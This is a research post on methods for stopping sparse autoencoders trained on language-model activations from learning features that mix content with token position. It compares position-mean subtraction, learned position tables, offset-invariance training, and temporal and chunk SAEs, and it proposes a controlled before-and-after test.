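A good training method would prevent the SAE from creating entangled features that the model doesn't have, without hiding those that it does. Several methods might do this, but nobody appears to have measured how they affect position dependence in a dictionary trained on a language model.

### Subtracting the average at each position

The simplest method changes the training data and leaves the SAE as it is:

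1. Run the model on many texts and average the activation vectors at each position.
2. Subtract from every activation the average for its position.
3. Train the SAE on the result.
4. Add the average back whenever the SAE's output has to replace the original activation.

For GPT-2 small, this requires storing only 1,024 averages of 768 numbers each, about 4 per cent of the size of an SAE with 12,288 features.

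To show what the subtraction does, we can use one entry of the activation that is 1 for "river" at position 15 and 0 in the other three of our four equally common cases.

| | "river" | "table" | Average | "river" minus "table" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 15, before | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Position 200, before | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Position 15, after | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Position 200, after | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

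Both averages are now 0, so position alone explains none of the variance. But changing "table" to "river" still adds 1 at position 15 and nothing at position 200, so the variance from the interaction is still 1/16. Its share of the total variance rises from a third to a half because the total has shrunk.

The subtraction also changes the value for "table", which was the same at both positions and now differs, so an SAE could learn a feature that fires on "table" only at position 15. This matters less for rare words. If "river" made up 1 per cent of tokens, the average at position 15 would be 0.01, and the values for other words would shift by only that much.

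Subtraction works much better against interactions that the SAE's threshold creates. In the earlier example, the position vector tripled a feature's strength at half of the positions, and removing that vector makes the feature's strength the same at every position. At the first layer of GPT-2 small, where the model only adds the token and position vectors, a researcher can subtract the position vectors themselves. Every feature of an SAE trained on the result has a total position effect of exactly 0.

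No published study appears to have trained a language-model SAE this way. In the nearest test, Delisle and Tan removed leading principal directions from Pythia-160M's activations before training. They trained pairs of SAEs from different starting weights and compared their top 50 features. The two SAEs shared 4 per cent of these features with no direction removed and 86 per cent with one removed. Removing more, up to 50, gave between 74 and 90 per cent. A single dominant signal can therefore strongly influence what an SAE learns, but this one consisted mostly of outlier tokens, and Delisle and Tan did not measure position dependence.

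Position averages would not remove those outliers either, because in Pythia models, unlike in GPT-2, they also occur after the first position. The averages should exclude these later outliers, which would distort them.

A linear probe for position is a poor check on this method. After the subtraction, every entry of the activation has zero correlation with every function of position, so the probe can't detect position even when the interaction is large. A small neural network still could, and moving passages to different positions would show whether the features respond to position.

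### A lookup table beside the dictionary

A second option is to let the SAE learn a vector for each position and add it to the output. *Tokenized SAEs* did this for tokens:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ + v(token)

Here v(token) is a row of a table with one learned vector for each vocabulary item. Only the decoder uses the table, so researchers compute feature activations as before. Because the table already supplies the typical activation for a word such as "river", fewer SAE features need to represent single words.

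On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, these SAEs reached the same reconstruction quality with about 25 per cent fewer active features. Across the layers tested, they matched the final results of ordinary TopK SAEs 6 to 10 times faster. At layer 16 of Pythia-1.4B, replacing the activations with the SAE's output raised the model's loss by 5.5 per cent, compared with 8.1 per cent for an ordinary SAE, though both were trained only briefly. The features also seemed less tied to single words. In a blind comparison of only 20 features per SAE, the average complexity score for TopK features rose from 1.7 to 3.0 out of 5.

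The table adds about 50,000 vectors, so the gain could come just from having a larger dictionary. In the comments on the post that accompanied *Tokenized SAEs*, the researchers reported that a version with about 6,000 features plus the table beat an ordinary SAE with about 49,000 features. This is good evidence that size alone doesn't explain the gain, although the ordinary SAE was still improving slightly faster when training stopped. The table tripled the size of their usual SAEs and added about 5 per cent to the computation. In layers 5 to 10, between 10 and 50 per cent of the features died.

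For position, we would replace v(token) with v(position). The table would be about a fiftieth of the size, and carrying the idea over would take a few changes:

- **Keeping the index:** SAE training usually shuffles activations and discards where they came from, so each activation has to keep its position.
- **Starting values:** The rows can start at the position averages. The token version starts each row at half the activation that the token produces directly after a start marker.
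- **Learning rate:** The token table needed a much higher learning rate than the rest of the SAE, partly because each row is used so rarely. A position row is used once every 1,024 tokens. With 30 active features out of 12,288, the average feature is used once every 410 tokens, so a smaller increase may be enough.
- **Length:** The table needs a row for every position at which anyone will use the SAE. The failures past the 128th token in *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs* show what happens without training on those positions.

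The table would weaken the incentive to learn joint features. A joint feature lowers the sparsity penalty only by replacing a separate window feature. If the table supplies position, the word feature is enough on its own, and a joint feature no longer lowers the penalty.

But the encoder still receives the position vector, which can push a feature across its threshold. Training would not rule this out, but would discourage it, since an unnecessary change in a feature's strength now adds to the reconstruction error. A commenter on the post suggested subtracting the table before the encoder as well. The researchers replied that they had earlier removed the token directions before the encoder, and that a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge then tended not to fire on "Golden", "Gate" or "Bridge". Removing position should cause less trouble, because a passage about the bridge is about the bridge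 wherever it appears in the text. Subtracting a position table before the encoder and adding it back after the decoder would amount to position-mean subtraction with averages that training can adjust.

A researcher can check whether the table has replaced the purely positional features by counting how many remain. The ordinary SAE for the first layer of GPT-2 small had about 50, and a dictionary with a working table should have almost none.

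### Predicting one run from another

The reader who proposed the position share also suggested training for invariance. The researcher runs the model twice on the same text with different random offsets, encodes the activation from one run and trains the SAE to predict the activation from the other:

loss = ‖x(c, k′) − x̂(f(x(c, k)))‖² + sparsity penalty

c is a token in its text, and k and k′ are the two offsets. The encoder has no information about k′, so the best prediction is the average activation over all offsets. Knowing k doesn't improve that prediction, so training doesn't reward including k in the code.

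This would remove interactions that subtraction leaves behind. In the two-by-two table, the target for "river" is the average of 1 and 0, or 0.5, whichever position the encoder receives. This works only if the rest of the activation identifies the word at both positions, since the encoder otherwise can't tell "river" at position 200 from "table". The method also removes interactions that the model really computes, so it is better suited to finding position-free features than to describing the layer faithfully.

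The second half of the suggestion for attention query and key dictionaries was to add relative position back later. Each pair of query and key features would get a weight that depends on the distance between the two tokens. The codes would then represent content, while the weights would capture how attention uses distance.

Nobody appears to have published a test of either half. The method doubles the work of collecting activations, and its error can't fall below the variance that position contributes plus any interaction. We estimated position's contribution at roughly 7 per cent in GPT-2's middle layers. Before comparing the method's reconstruction with that of an ordinary SAE, one would have to add the position averages for k′ to its output.

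The way to vary a passage's position also depends on the model. GPT-2 looks positions up in a table, and a 128-token passage can start at 897 different places within its 1,024 trained positions. *SeqPE* (2025), which introduces a new position encoding and trains it partly on shifted indices, calls such training infeasible for lookup tables, but the problem arises when the indices run past the end of the table. In a rotary model, shifting the indices changes nothing, so the researcher would have to put different amounts of text before the passage instead. The SAE would then also learn to ignore what that text was about, and might lose features that depend on distant context.

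A suitable check is to move new passages to offsets that training did not use. Their features should keep the same strengths.

### Using the order of the text

Ordinary SAEs treat every token as a separate example. A property such as "this passage is about botany" holds for hundreds of tokens in a row, but the sparsity penalty applies to its feature at each one, so the SAE may drop the feature where it helps least. The feature then turns on and off within the passage for reasons unrelated to its meaning.

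Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, encourage some features to stay steady from one token to the next. They reserve 20 per cent of the dictionary for "high-level" features, which are trained to reconstruct the activation as well as they can on their own. The remaining 80 per cent help reconstruct what those features miss. An extra loss term is lower when a token's high-level code is more similar to that of the preceding token than to those of tokens from other texts in the batch.

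On Gemma 2 2B, these SAEs explained 75 per cent of the variance, against 76 per cent for an ordinary SAE, and the features' labels scored equally well. The largest jump between neighbouring tokens, averaged over features and scaled by the change in the activation, was 0.10 for the high-level features, 0.15 for the others and 0.13 for the ordinary SAE. Probes also recovered a text's topic better from the new SAEs. The method needs the preceding token's activation for every training example, so batches must be smaller to fit in the same memory.

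A feature can be steady between neighbouring tokens and still depend on position, because position also changes slowly. A feature that rises evenly from 0 to 1 over 1,024 tokens changes by only 0.001 per token, yet position explains all of its variance. The window feature is also steady between most neighbours, since it switches on once and off once per text.

The extra loss may even favour positional features. If ten features divide the text into equal ranges, a token and its predecessor almost always fall in the same range, but a token from a random place in another text does so only one time in ten. Position therefore helps the SAE pick out the right neighbour. This advantage would disappear if the matching token came from a distant part of the same text and the wrong candidates came from the same index in other texts. Bhalla and colleagues tried matching tokens from up to 24 places back,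 which is still a short distance in a long text. A probe then did 11 percentage points better at recognising which text a token came from, and 10 points worse at recognising its part of speech.

In a dataset of preferred and rejected chatbot replies, they found that features labelled "transition words and phrases" and "legal and formal language" were stronger in the rejected replies, which averaged 49 tokens, than in the preferred ones, which averaged 38. The differences in strength correlated with the differences in length. Longer replies may contain more formal language, or the features may strengthen later in a text regardless of content. Moving the same sentences to different positions would distinguish these explanations.

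Chunk-level SAEs give each stretch of text a single code. In September 2026, Wang, Yang and colleagues trained three versions on Qwen3.5-9B, each with 65,536 features (*Beyond Token Scale*). They took neighbouring chunks of 32 to 512 tokens from the same document, ran each through the model separately with position indices restarting from zero, and averaged the activations within each chunk.

- **Mean-Chunk** reconstructs the chunk's own average.
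- **Cross-Chunk** predicts the average of the neighbouring chunk.
- **Joint-Chunk** does both, using half of the dictionary for the neighbour.

In random samples of 1,000 features, a language model judged that 34.8 per cent of Mean-Chunk's features represented a stable high-level concept, compared with 17.2 per cent of an ordinary SAE's. Cross-Chunk did best at matching passages that came from the same document but shared few words. The right passage was among its top five candidates 77.0 per cent of the time, compared with 64.1 per cent for a temporal SAE.

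When activations are averaged over a chunk, the average position signal depends on the chunk's length, because every chunk starts at index zero. If the signal at position t is 1/t, as in the earlier construction, its average is 0.127 over 32 tokens and 0.013 over 512. A chunk feature could therefore respond to length as well as topic. Wang and colleagues matched the candidates by length in their retrieval test, so length can't be a clue there. A test for position should also run the same chunk with different amounts of text in front of it.

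A chunk's code also doesn't show which token caused a feature to fire, so it can't replace an ordinary dictionary for testing whether a feature responds to "river". Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found a similar loss of detail when they averaged over whole turns of a conversation. A judging model picked the right turn out of ten 74 per cent of the time using the averaged features, compared with 95 per cent using token-level features. But 77 per cent of the time, it preferred the averaged features as a complete description of the turn.

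### Whether removing position removes too much

One objection to leaving position out of a dictionary is that models use it, so the dictionary would describe them badly. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence from image models that add a learned vector for the location of each patch. In each of four models, about 20 of an SAE's 3,840 features covered bands of rows or columns. Shuffling these features' activations among the patches, with the image unchanged, cut classification accuracy by 24 to 31 percentage points. In language models, line-breaking depends on features that count characters.

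Absolute position may matter less to language models in ordinary prediction. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) compares models' predictions with word counts taken at different offsets from the start of the training windows. It reports that large models are strongly invariant to position without being trained for it.

The main reply to the objection is that position can be modelled separately. Subtraction and the lookup table both add the position vector back to the output, so a model running on the SAE's reconstruction still receives it. Some models also separate position from meaning when their design allows it. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) studies multi-head latent attention, which compresses the information behind a token's keys and values into one short vector and supplies position through a separate rotary pathway. The model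 could have kept position in the compressed vector too, but it learned to leave it out.

A table of position vectors covers only the additive part of position, so it can't represent a combination such as "the next word does not fit on this line". If the model computes such a combination, the dictionary should keep it. A table for absolute position also leaves distance from the start of a line or sentence in the activations.

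Deleting positional features after training is a less reliable alternative because the remaining features and the SAE's reconstruction error can also contain position information. When Mannes and colleagues set the positional features to zero in one model, a probe could still identify a patch's exact location 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent by chance. When they added the reconstruction error back, accuracy returned to between 57 and 93 per cent across the four models.

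### A before-and-after test

A fair comparison would train an ordinary SAE and a modified one on the same activations and measure the interaction share of their features:

1. Use the same dictionary size, training text and number of active features, and train each design from several starting weights. Count a lookup table as one active feature, so that an SAE with 29 active features and a table competes with an ordinary one with 30.
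2. Add position back to the modified SAE's output and compare reconstruction errors. If they differ, vary the number of active features in both designs and compare the results where both quantities match.
3. Match the errors in each range of positions too. Gao and colleagues found later tokens harder to reconstruct, so equal averages could hide a modified SAE that does worse late in the text.
4. Choose a fixed set of words and topics, and find the features that respond to them in each dictionary. Otherwise, a design could improve its score by letting mixed features die and leaving their words unrepresented.
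5. Move the same passages to the same offsets for both dictionaries, and compute each feature's position share and interaction share.
6. Divide the interaction share by 1 minus the position share. In the two-by-two table, the raw share rose from a third to a half although the interaction had not changed. The corrected figure is a half both times.
7. Measure the interaction in each feature's input before the threshold as well. An interaction that is already there comes from the model's activations, and one that appears only afterwards comes from the SAE.

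The results should include the full range of shares, because a few badly mixed features can matter more than a small change in the average. They should also include the number of dead features, which was high in some of the SAEs with token tables.

The first layer of GPT-2 small would be the best place to start, because any interaction there must come from the SAE. Subtracting the position vectors has to reduce that interaction to zero. A table used only by the decoder might leave some interaction, and the amount left would show whether the encoder needs the subtraction too.
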